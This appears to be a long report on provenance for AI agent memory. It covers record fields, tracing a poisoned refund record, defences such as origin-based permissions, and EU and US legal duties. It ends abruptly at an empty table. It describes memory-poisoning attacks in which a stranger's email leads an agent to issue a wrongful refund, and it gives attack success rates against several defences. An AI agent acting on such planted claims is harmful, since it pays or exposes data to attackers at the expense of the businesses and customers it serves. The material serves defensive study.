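OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to attach provenance to every memory, according to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a paper on how coding agents lose track of sources when they summarise. Researchers have proposed overlapping sets of fields for recording it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists the source, time, writer, evidence, confidence and applicable policy. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that stores which agent wrote a record, through which protocol, how trusted that agent was at the time, and every later change.

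The table uses invented values to show the record behind the shop's refund. In this version of the story, the service combined something the real buyer had said with a claim from a stranger's email.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Account 8817 bought order 12345, which arrived damaged | The same |
| Identifier | 5120 | 5120, version 1 |
| Written by | Missing | The memory company's extraction model, August release |
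| Written at | 1 November 2026 | 1 November 2026, 14:06 UTC |
| Session | Missing | Email session 7731 |
| Source | Missing | Email 204, from an outside address |
| Derived from | Missing | Record 4410, "Order 12345 arrived damaged", from the buyer's chat on 31 October |
| Permitted use | Missing | Writing replies; not payments or identity checks |
| Expires | Missing | 1 December 2026, or when the shop closes the order |

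Ordinary software, rather than the extraction model, has to fill in these fields from what it can detect, such as the channel a message arrived through. If the model fills them in, a stranger can write "confirmed by shop staff" in an email, and the resulting memory may be labeled as more trustworthy than it is.

The expiry field needs an event as well as a date. Couchbase's *Agent Memory API Reference* (2026) lets developers set an expiry time on stored memories, which suits facts that gradually go out of date. But many facts become false because something happened, as a reply points out in *How do you stop an AI's guess from quietly becoming "fact" in the next tool?*, a forum thread for users of the coding tool Cursor. The reply suggests linking each fact to something observable, such as a setting in the project's code, and treating the fact as a guess when the observable thing changes.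 For the shop, that is the status of the order.

### Tracing the refund back

Suppose the agent refunds account 8817 on 10 November and the real buyer complains. An investigator could work backwards like this:

1. Find the refund call in the agent developer's log and open the prompt behind it, which contains record 5120. The log should also hold the memory search, the records it returned and their ranking.
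2. Open the record's sources. Record 4410 is true and names no buyer, so the claim about account 8817 came from email 204.
3. Compare the email with the record. If the sender wrote "I bought order 12345", the extraction model accurately summarised a lie. If the sender only asked whether the order was theirs, the model turned a question into a fact, and the memory provider has to explain why.
4. Check the permitted use, which excluded payments. If the service returned the record without that field, the provider is partly at fault. If the field arrived and the control software ignored it, the agent developer is.
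5. Find every other record derived from email 204, correct or delete it, and check what the agent did with it.

With the "before" version, the investigator would get no further than a sentence and a date.

The last step is possible only if records link to their parents. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, includes these links because nobody can tell from a record's text whether one of its ancestors is private, untrusted or revoked. Restoring the whole store to its state on 31 October would also remove the false record, but would delete everything true that customers had said since.

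### What memory products record today

Several products offer some of these fields. Agent Memory, a service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, exposes the original session's identifier and a timestamp for each memory, according to TinyFish. Cloudflare also numbers the lines of each transcript so that a memory can be traced to its source, and replaces words such as "yesterday" with dates, according to notes on the company's announcement in sysdesign-wiki's *Agents that remember* (2026). Cloudflare (2026) shows developers how to offer memory recall as a tool that the model calls. Developers who do this and log tool calls will also have a record of recalls.

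According to the notes, Cloudflare computes each message's identifier from the session, the speaker's role and the text, and ignores a message whose identifier it already holds. This prevents duplicates when a developer submits a conversation twice. It could also cause trouble for an investigator, because if a customer answered "yes" to two different questions in one session, the store would keep only one "yes".

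TinyFish reports that GitHub attaches citations to the memories its Copilot agent keeps about a code repository. A reader can open the cited code and check whether it still supports the memory. The citation does not identify whose work led to the memory. This matters because the work of any contributor with write access and memory switched on can lead to a memory that other people's agents later use.

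LiquidMetal AI has a fuller record, with fields for the session, the time, the creator or source, and what caused the memory. Combining creator and source in one field is a weakness, because the investigator needs to know both. In the shop's case, the creator was an extraction model and the source was a stranger.

Alibaba Cloud's *Memory Storage API* lets developers list and retrieve old versions of memory files, but it also lets them irreversibly redact a version, so the history may be incomplete. Anthropic's built-in memory involves the same trade-off between allowing redaction and keeping a complete history.

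An agent's users usually see less than its developer does. ChatGPT users can open a panel showing which past chats contributed to an answer, but TinyFish notes that the panel may show only some of them and that it disappears when someone shares the conversation. Google's help page suggests asking Gemini whether it used past chats, but the reply is poor evidence because the same model generates it. TinyFish found no product that links each claim in an answer to the stored material behind it, the person who contributed that material and the conditions under which the service stored it.

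Records can also lose their provenance when they move between services. *memorywire* (2026) explains that MCP has no memory operations of its own. A developer can wrap a memory service in three MCP tools for remembering, recalling and forgetting, but this leaves no standard place for a record's type or the rules on its use. The paper proposes a common format. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that saving a record to a shared store may keep or narrow the group entitled to use it, but should never silently widen that group.

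### How much a warning helps

The simplest way to use a record's source is to tell the model about it. Arcade.dev, which makes software for connecting agents to tools, tested a server that precedes stored context with a warning that another agent wrote the text and that it may be out of date. Argha's *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, the abstract of a talk scheduled for October 2026, reports that the warning reduced one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3% in controlled tests.

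The abstract does not define that class or name the models, the tasks or the number of trials. wal.sh's *AGNTCon + MCPCon North America 2026*, a set of conference notes, lists the benchmark as unpublished. The result is therefore a reason to try warnings, but a buyer can't assume a similar drop elsewhere. Argha acknowledges that some kinds of attack remain unsolved.

AAIF calls the drop "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". An attacker can plant several notes, and if each has an independent one-in-three chance of working, planting five gives an 87% chance that at least one works.

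A warning is more text in the prompt, and a model may give it too little weight, whereas a rule in the control software doesn't depend on the model's judgment. When the agent requests the refund, the software finds that the account number came from a record whose permitted use excludes payments, and it refuses the call however persuasive the email is. Arcade.dev's design goes part of the way by classifying the risk of write operations. It also records who wrote each piece of context and when, and stores hashes of the relevant files so that a later agent can detect changes.

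### Binding permission to a memory's origin

A flat ban on using memories for actions would be safe but often impractical. A supplier may really have changed its bank details by email, and the agent may need to pay the new account. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a rule with an approved way through. Software outside the model sets each record's permission when the record is written, according to where it came from:

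- **Outside text**, such as an email or web page, can't support any consequential action.
- **The agent's own notes** can inform its answers.
- **Input from the user or a trusted tool** can support actions.

Anything derived from outside text keeps the lowest permission level, even if the new wording looks harmless. To pay a supplier's new account, for example, the agent needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or fresh approval from the user. The user's approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and can be used only once.

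Louck ties permission to origin because an attacker can fake other grounds for trusting a memory. If the agent summarises a hostile email in its own words, the summary looks like the agent's own note and may lose its link to the email. A trusted tool may repeat the attacker's claim and so appear to vouch for it. The attacker may also send several messages that seem to confirm one another.

Louck proved for a small model that under this rule outside text never triggers an action without the required confirmation or approval. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and a computer checked all 3,270 of its reachable states. In the same model, rules based on a record's text or on its links to earlier records could fail. A computer also checked the key step in extending the result to larger systems, but Louck argued the rest by hand.

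Louck then ran attacks on agents built with eight language models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through.

| Basis for permission | Direct attack | Attack with a disguised origin |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Score for how trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% |
| Links to earlier records | 0% | 47% |
| Origin | 0% | 0% |

All four still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The zeros in the last row are unsurprising, because the software blocks such actions by design. We learn more from the failures of the other defences, although Louck built both the benchmark and the versions of those defences tested.

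A separate test on Mem0 is more relevant to deciding who is responsible. Without a defence, agents acted on poisoned memories in half of 96 attempts. With Louck's rule they never did, and they still carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, but the rule still worked because the permissions were kept in a separate log that Mem0 couldn't alter. An agent developer can therefore enforce such a rule even if the memory provider provides no record of where memories came from.

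The proofs assume that the labels are correct from the start. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's false output gets a trusted label. Louck names this as the main remaining risk. A developer who had listed postmark-mcp as trusted would have faced this risk.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps outside memories away from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, reads them and passes on references that the main model can't open. An outside value reaches a sensitive tool only if the user has typed it or confirmed that exact value for that exact tool. The paper proves that this holds for interactions of any length, with the core of the proof checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

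PerMIT lets an agent reuse a confirmation. If an employee confirms account 8817 for one refund, the agent can later use that number for another refund without asking again. Louck's approvals each work only once, which suits payments better.

Jiang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks when a language model made the confirmation decisions. But one of the four models they tested as agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had resisted every attack without any defence. The researchers also did not search for attacks tailored to the confirming models. Poor confirmation decisions also made agents less useful. With Kimi K2.5, replacing an ideal decision-maker with one small model reduced a usefulness score from 90 to 50 out of 100.

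Neither system can verify whether a memory is true. Jiang and colleagues state that "trust" in their design means provenance and authorisation, not factual correctness. The shop therefore still has to check the buyer in its order system.

### What provenance costs

The fields take little space. At one kilobyte per record, a million records would need about one gigabyte. Checking them is also fast. Louck's check takes about a millionth of a second, compared with about two seconds for having a model judge the text. Storing the original conversations takes more space, but a reference to email 204 is of little use once someone has deleted the email.

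Keeping records of where memories come from creates a privacy problem. A source field reveals who said what, and it may name somebody who never used the agent. Deleting the original message may leave its content in summaries, though links between records help the provider find those copies. If a shop must erase an email that a memory came from, the provider could keep the time, the session and a hash of the email, where data-protection law allows. Anyone who still had the email could show that it was the source. The provider should compute the hash with a secret key, since an outsider could otherwise recover a short message by guessing.

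Merged summaries are harder to label. Record 5120 contains a true report of damage and a false claim about the buyer, and one label has to cover both. If the label follows the less trusted source, the agent can no longer rely on the damage report. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each record separately and rejects the cruder practice of giving a whole session the label of its least trusted source. But when a model condenses 20 messages into one paragraph, nobody can be sure which of them influenced a given sentence. Louck tried refusing every action whose source was unclear. This stopped attacks that used a summary to hide their source, but it also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear source.

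The practical solution is to store claims from different sources separately. The shop's service could keep the damage report and the stranger's claim as two records, each with its own label, and let the control software place them side by side in the prompt. This would require more records and longer prompts.

### What a memory provider could disclose

The fields describe individual records, but a buyer choosing a memory service or an insurer pricing the risk needs information about the whole service. The provider holds most of that information.

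| Subject | What the provider could publish | What a customer can check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and ranking | The date and nature of each change, and the model in use | That behaviour has changed, through repeated tests, but not why |
| Separation between customers | How it separates records, search indexes and any models it trains on them | Whether a phrase stored in one test account turns up in another |
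| Poisoning and accuracy tests | The test, the version and settings, and all the results | The results, if the test is public and the customer can use the same settings |
| Retention and deletion | How long it keeps conversations, records, logs and backups | Whether a deleted record still appears in a search or by its identifier, but not whether it is in a backup |
| Sub-suppliers | Which companies process the data, where, and since when | Almost nothing on a hosted service |

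A test that finds no memories leaking between two accounts rules out only the most basic failure to keep them separate. For example, a Mem0 bug made searches ignore most filters, but only with one external database, so a customer testing with a different database would have missed it.

A provider can mislead readers by reporting that its filter stopped every poisoning attack without mentioning how many harmless records it rejected. When Louck used a language model to score memories for malice, the only setting that stopped every disguised attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that let all legitimate actions through, about 26% of the attacks succeeded. A provider should therefore publish the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless records rejected, both for the same version and settings, and repeat the test whenever it changes the extraction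 model.

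## Legal duties to secure, document and report

EU law requires some of this disclosure even before anything has gone wrong. Whether a memory provider or plugin author must comply depends largely on how it supplies the component. Different rules apply to software that customers install, services that run on the supplier's own servers, and free open-source code.

### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

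The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software and hardware sold in the EU. It covers software that users run on their own systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarizes guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July 2026. Under that guidance, a phone app, for example, is covered, but a web application that people use only through a browser is not, unless it supports a product's functions. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) suggests that regulators will refer to it.

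The Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. They fall on the manufacturer, the company that puts the product on the market under its own name. A developer that assembles bought-in components into an installable agent is the manufacturer of the whole agent. If the shop's agent runs entirely on the developer's servers and people use it through a browser, the Act probably does not cover it, so the developer would have no duty under the Act to check its components.

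### Whether the Act covers a hosted memory service

Suppose the developer sells the shop an installable agent that keeps its memories with a hosted service. The Act also covers a manufacturer's own remote data processing, so the developer needs to know whether the memory service counts. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security firm's analysis, lists three conditions that must all hold:

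- The service processes data at a distance.
- Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
- The manufacturer designed and developed the service's software, or another company did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

A hosted memory service normally meets the conditions about distance and function, because the agent can't recall a customer's history without it. Whether the service qualifies therefore usually depends on who developed the software. The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* (2026) explains that software developed under the manufacturer's responsibility is made to order and is owned, not licensed, by the manufacturer. A memory service sold to many customers does not meet these criteria.

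In the draft's example, a bank adds another company's support chat to its app. The chat isn't the bank's own remote processing, but the bank must treat it like a third-party component by assessing the risks, keeping it away from core banking functions and checking the supplier. According to Schutzwerk, the final guidance takes the same approach to storage rented from another company.

The agent developer therefore answers to the regulator for the memory service inside its product. The memory provider has no duties under the Act merely because an agent uses its service, but it may itself be a manufacturer. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) warns that if a vendor supplies a local component that works only with the vendor's own servers, the Act may cover both the component and the servers. Many memory providers supply such client libraries or plugins.

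The Cyber Resilience Act may still apply to a client library that a memory provider gives away. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that free open-source software can count as placed on the market if the company uses it to make money from another product or service. A memory provider that offers a free library in order to sell its hosted service could therefore be responsible for both. This is the most likely way the Act would apply to a hosted memory provider, though the result depends on the details of each product.

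| How the company supplies the memory | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| General hosted service used by an installed agent | Like a component, which the agent developer must check |
| Service built to the agent developer's design and owned by it | Part of the agent developer's product |
| Installed client that works only with the provider's own hosted service | The provider's product, including the service |
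| Free open-source package from a company that also sells a paid version | Lighter duties for the free version |
| Agent and memory that both run only on remote servers | Outside the Act |

A hosted service outside the Act may fall under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important networks and services. NIS2 applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers, roughly those with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover. A start-up that offers only a hosted memory service could therefore fall outside both laws. Larger providers may instead have duties under both. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that the guidance leaves some cloud services with overlapping duties.

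### Checking and supporting components

The Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components, including free ones, with the level of diligence depending on the risk. A manufacturer can check whether a component has a CE mark (its maker's declaration that it meets EU rules), look at its history of security updates, search vulnerability databases or run extra tests.

CE marks will be of limited use at first because many existing components won't have one. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) adds that, by then, the EU had not yet listed any technical standard that manufacturers could follow to be presumed compliant.

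Vulnerability databases help developers find flaws in memory software but contain little about how a service handles what people tell it. A developer could learn from one that version 1.0.0 of Mem0's server accepted commands from anyone, but not that a service stores strangers' claims as facts. The developer of an agent that can make payments should therefore include poisoning tests in due diligence on the memory service.

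Manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities, including those in components, for a support period of at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. If a developer sells an agent after December 2027 that contains OpenMemory, the component Mem0 discontinued, the developer would have to repair any new flaws itself or replace the component.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must normally report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the manufacturer does not have to report the flaw if the maintainer already knows about it or if the component no longer has a maintainer. The manufacturer must still deal with the flaw in its own product.

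The manufacturer must keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. It doesn't have to publish the list, but regulators can request it. The Act's minimum is less demanding than CISA's, and a compliant list could name a memory library but omit an unpatched database package that the library depends on.

If the hosted memory provider replaces its extraction model, the agent developer doesn't have to put its product through a new conformity assessment. The *CRA draft guidance* explains that even a major change to a third-party cloud service is not a "substantial modification" of the product. But it encourages manufacturers to make sure that suppliers tell them about changes, because they may need to revise their risk assessment. The Act gives the developer no direct right to this information, so the developer should ask for it in the contract.

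### Open-source authors and marketplaces

An individual who publishes a free open-source plugin and makes no money from it is outside the Act. However, a company that offers both free and paid versions of its open-source software is, according to Orrick, a manufacturer for the paid version and has the duties of an open-source steward for the free one. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use.

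Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with regulators. They must also report exploited flaws and severe incidents, but only to the extent that they are involved in the project. They can't put a CE mark on the software, and regulators can't fine them under the Act. The Cybersecurity Coalition points out that the Commission did not clarify whether incidental support is enough to make a company a steward.

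These exemptions protect volunteers, but they also leave many plugin developers with no duties under the Act. The developer of postmark-mcp, for example, was an individual with a free package before he added the malicious line to it. A company that sold an agent containing the package would have had to check it.

The Act doesn't treat a site as a distributor merely because it hosts software in an open repository. A marketplace has a distributor's duties only if it supplies the software commercially. Skills.sh would therefore probably have had no duty under the Act to check the cloned Paperclip skills. It is also doubtful that the Act covers a skill made up only of written instructions, because it defines software as computer code.

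### Reporting within 24 hours

The reporting duties started early, on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They also apply to products sold before that date and continue after the support period ends. Manufacturers report through a single EU platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

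| Deadline | Vulnerability that an attacker is exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning | Early warning, including whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | General details of the flaw and of any protective measures | Initial assessment and any protective measures |
| Final report | Up to 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | Up to one month after the 72-hour notice |

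The manufacturer must also inform affected users. From December 2027, regulators can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The time limit for reporting starts when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw in its product. The publication of a flaw in a component doesn't automatically start it. Schutzwerk advises manufacturers to check whether their product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach it there, and whether anyone is exploiting it there. A developer whose product contains OpenMemory therefore doesn't have to report CVE-2026-59705 merely because a way to exploit it is public, but does have to report it if its logs show an intruder using the flaw to write false memories in the product.

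An incident can count as severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the integrity or confidentiality of important data, even if no attacker is involved. The Mem0 bug that ignored search filters could qualify if it showed one customer's records to another. A summary that drops the condition from a refund request is harder to describe as a security incident. Memory poisoning through an ordinary email falls in between, because the attacker corrupts important data without breaking into anything.

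cyberresilienceact.eu notes that the platform doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware that someone was exploiting a flaw. Manufacturers should therefore keep a dated record of each assessment in case a regulator or judge asks whether they reported on time.

### Written agreements under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment. It requires the developer of a high-risk agent and any supplier of its tools, services or components to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The help must be enough for the developer to meet its own duties under the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, with the latest amendments).

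The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so its memory provider doesn't need such an agreement. If a recruitment company used the same memory service in an agent that ranks job applicants, the agreement would be required.

Suppliers that make tools, services or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A developer would therefore need an agreement with Mem0 to use its hosted platform in a hiring agent, but not to use its open-source package. Either way, the developer still has to meet every requirement for the finished agent.

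The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

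A deployer can take over the developer's duties by changing an agent's purpose. If the shop used its support agent to screen job applicants, the shop would become the company responsible for a high-risk system. The original developer would then have to give the shop technical documentation and access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failure modes. It would be exempt if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system.

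#### What suppliers may fail to pass on

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains why written agreements will be difficult for agents. An agent may connect to an outside service only while running, so the service's operator may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system. The developer may not know who supplies its suppliers. It must retain the logs it controls, but it usually can't see the logs of services it reaches over the internet.

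The missing logs could matter most for memory, because only the provider's logs may show how a false record such as 5120 was written. A useful agreement would therefore give the developer access to the record's history and the provider's logs of the search.

Schnurr proposes that each supplier collect the necessary information from its own suppliers and pass it on. Suppliers would also report updates, new risks and serious incidents, including those in other customers' systems, without being asked. With such reports from a memory service, a developer could learn of a poisoning attack before it reached the developer's own agent.

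Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers that contract directly with the developer for the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it. This would be fair to a plugin author who doesn't know that a hiring agent calls its server. But it would leave the memory provider's own model supplier with no direct duty to the developer, so the developer would depend on a contract it hadn't signed.

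Schnurr argues from hypothetical scenarios and doesn't measure how often suppliers withhold information. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that published the paper, and large suppliers would benefit from narrower duties. However, Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the conclusions.

The law allows the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms. The Commission had planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, but in June 2026 Schnurr was still calling for guidance on which suppliers the rule covers and what they must share.

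### Duties when memories contain personal data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more likely than either of these acts to bind a hosted memory provider today. It has applied since May 2018, regardless of the provider's size or whether customers install anything. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here, the shop is normally the controller, the agent developer is its processor, and the memory company is a sub-processor hired by the developer.

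Article 28 requires a written contract at each step. The memory company may use the data only as instructed, must keep it secure, and must delete or return it when the service ends. If the memory company uses customers' records for its own purposes, such as training its models, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

The agent developer needs the shop's written authorisation before it sends conversations to a memory company. The shop can approve that company by name or give a general authorisation. Under a general authorisation, the developer must tell the shop about any planned change of sub-processor so that the shop can object. If the memory company wants to use another company's model for extraction, the shop must authorise the model's provider too.

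This rule covers companies rather than software, so a memory provider must announce a switch to another model company. It may not have to announce a new model from the same company, even if the new model changes what the service remembers. The notices of change discussed earlier therefore have to go further than the GDPR requires.

A plugin author who only publishes code for others to run is normally neither a controller nor a processor, because they receive no personal data. The operator of a remote plugin that receives customers' names and orders is normally a controller or a processor.

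The GDPR requires a processor that discovers a personal data breach to notify the controller without undue delay. The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, the controller must also tell them. Accidental disclosure counts as a breach, so a memory service that gives one customer's address to another may have caused one even if nobody attacked it. A false record can violate the GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate.

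#### Compensation under Article 82

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss and other harm, such as distress, caused by a violation of the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that claimants must prove the violation actually harmed them, but that the harm doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. A well-founded fear that someone will misuse leaked data can count as harm.

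A controller is liable for harm from processing that violates the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

If several companies are responsible for harm from the same processing, they are jointly and severally liable, which means the injured person can claim the whole loss from any one of them. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares, a right called recourse. Suppose a leak of memory records causes a customer €1,000 of harm, and the memory company was 70% responsible and the shop 30%. The customer can claim the full €1,000 from the shop without finding out which supplier leaked the records. The shop can then recover €700 from the memory company, but to do so it has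 to find out where the leak happened.

Article 82 doesn't cover every failure of an agent. If a false memory leads the shop to refund a stranger, the loss doesn't automatically give the shop a data protection claim. EU law on defective products has separate rules on compensation.

### Purchasing rules and voluntary standards elsewhere

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. It has relied more on the government's power as a buyer. After the SolarWinds attack, a presidential order in May 2021 called for stricter security in federal software. In 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to have their software suppliers sign a statement that they followed secure development practices.

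The budget office withdrew this requirement in January 2026. Agencies now choose what assurance to ask for, and they can still ask for the signed statement or a bill of materials. Even before then, the requirement would rarely have applied to a memory provider whose service was part of another company's agent, because the supplier of the finished product signed the statement. The budget office had clarified in 2023 that agencies did not need statements from the makers of third-party components.

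State laws on data breaches are more likely to affect a US memory provider. They generally require a company that holds personal data for another business to notify that business of a breach. The details, including which data the laws cover, vary by state.

NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It covers agents' security and identity, and how to authorise what they do. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a contract or rule makes them compulsory, but a court could consider them when deciding what a careful developer would have done.

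Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to agree on responsibilities with their outside suppliers, but it is voluntary, so it places no legal duty on memory providers or plugin authors.

### Who has which duty

| Party | Duty | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of an installable agent | Check components, keep a bill of materials and provide security support | 11 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
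| Any manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, possibly including a memory provider or plugin company | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | National market surveillance authorities |
| Open-source steward | Keep a security policy, cooperate with regulators and make limited reports | 11 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities, without fines |
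| Individual author of a free, unmonetised open-source plugin | None under the Cyber Resilience Act | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Medium-sized or large hosted memory provider | Manage security risks and report significant incidents under NIS2 | October 2024 deadline for national laws; actual dates vary | National cybersecurity authorities |
| Developer of a high-risk agent and its suppliers, except exempt open-source suppliers | Agree in writing on information, access and help | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | National market surveillance authorities |
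| Memory provider that processes personal data for a customer | Follow instructions, obtain approval for sub-processors, keep data secure and report breaches | 25 May 2018 | Data protection authorities, and courts for compensation |
| Software supplier to a US federal agency | Provide whatever assurance the agency's contract requires | Set by the contract; the uniform requirement ended in January 2026 | The purchasing agency |

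## Who pays for harm under EU law

A developer can fulfil all of these duties and still owe money when its agent harms someone. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

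The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", which would have left products placed on the market that day under neither the old law nor the new one. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date. An agent first sold on or before 8 December stays under the old law unless an update or its own continued learning later changes it substantially.

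The directive compensates only people, not companies, so the shop can't use it to recover a refund that its agent paid to a stranger. Suppose instead that a homeowner buys a household agent that controls the heating and keeps its memories with a hosted service. In January, the agent acts on a false record that the owner has drained the pipes and left for the winter. It switches off the heating, the pipes burst, and water ruins the floors and furniture. Whether anyone has to pay the owner depends on five questions:

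1. Is the faulty part a product?
2. Is it a component of the agent?
3. Was it within the agent developer's control?
4. Who is liable?
5. Does the directive cover this kind of damage?

### Products, components and control

The directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It therefore covers an agent that runs only in a browser, although the Cyber Resilience Act probably would not. Information is not a product, and the directive's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it) give e-books and mere source code as examples.

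A component is any physical or digital item that someone builds into a product or connects to it. The term includes a "related service", a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. A hosted memory service normally qualifies. This definition doesn't depend on who developed the software, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's test for remote data processing.

A component is within the developer's control if the developer integrates or supplies it, or agrees to someone else doing so. Presenting another company's service as part of the agent is enough. A component is not within the developer's control just because the developer made a connection technically possible, recommended certain brands, or did not prohibit the component.

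The European Parliament and Council illustrate this with a smart television that the manufacturer presents as including a video app. The buyer has to download the app from another company's website, but the television manufacturer is still liable, alongside the app's manufacturer, for defects in the app.

### Three ways a part reaches an agent

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A court should consider the product's ability to learn after its sale, its cybersecurity, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it.

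#### The developer builds in a memory service

The memory service is within the developer's control because the developer chose and connected it. If a defect in the service made the agent unsafe, the homeowner can claim from both the developer and the memory provider. The developer remains liable even if it tested the service carefully and read its audit reports.

The developer also can't avoid liability by arguing that the provider caused the fault when it replaced its extraction model after the sale, possibly without telling the developer. Manufacturers stay liable for later defects in the services and updates they have authorised.

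If the developer is outside the EU, the owner can also claim from the importer or the developer's authorised representative, a company in the EU that the developer has appointed in writing. A consumer who subscribes directly to a hosted American agent may find that neither exists. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Wagner (2026) warns that representatives often act for many foreign manufacturers and may not have the money to pay claims, and suggests requiring them to buy insurance.

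ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. A heating company that puts its logo on the household agent would be liable even if it wrote none of the software.

#### A marketplace lists a plugin

Now suppose the heating failed because of a defective thermostat plugin from a marketplace. If the agent developer advertised the agent as including that plugin, the developer is in the same position as the television manufacturer, and both the developer and the plugin's manufacturer are liable.

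The developer's liability is less clear if it runs a directory of plugins that it has reviewed. The plugin's manufacturer could argue that by approving a plugin, the developer authorises its connection to the agent. The developer could answer that a listing is only a recommendation. If courts accept the manufacturer's argument, a developer that reviews plugins will take on more liability than one that lets users install anything. The directive's wording allows this outcome, though it would unfortunately discourage developers from reviewing plugins.

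An independent marketplace is liable only in narrow circumstances. If it supplies the plugin commercially, it is a distributor. An injured person can ask a distributor to name a liable company in the EU or the distributor's own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. The same rule applies to a platform where consumers make contracts with traders, if an average consumer would think the plugin came from the platform or from a trader under its control. A site that only links to free skills on GitHub probably fits neither description. A commercial marketplace should still record who its publishers are, because an account name such as karli-paperclip would not identify a company that an injured person could sue.

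#### The user connects a plugin alone

If the homeowner types in the address of an MCP server that the developer has never heard of, the developer has only made the connection possible, and the server is outside the developer's control. The homeowner therefore has to claim from the server's manufacturer. That claim can succeed only if the server is itself a product that someone supplied commercially.

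The developer may still be liable for a defect in the agent. The developer should expect users to connect plugins, and a court may decide that a safe agent would have stopped a thermostat plugin from reading unrelated files. Plugin4Shell is a clearer example, because the fault lay in coding agents that installed code other than the version the user had approved.

| Set-up | Within the agent developer's control? | Who may be liable for the defective part |
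|---|---|---|
| Developer builds in a hosted memory service | Yes | Agent developer and memory provider |
| Developer presents a marketplace plugin as part of the agent | Yes | Agent developer and plugin manufacturer |
| User installs a plugin from an independent marketplace | Normally not | Plugin manufacturer, and occasionally the marketplace |
| User connects a plugin alone | No | Plugin manufacturer |

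### Which losses the directive covers

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
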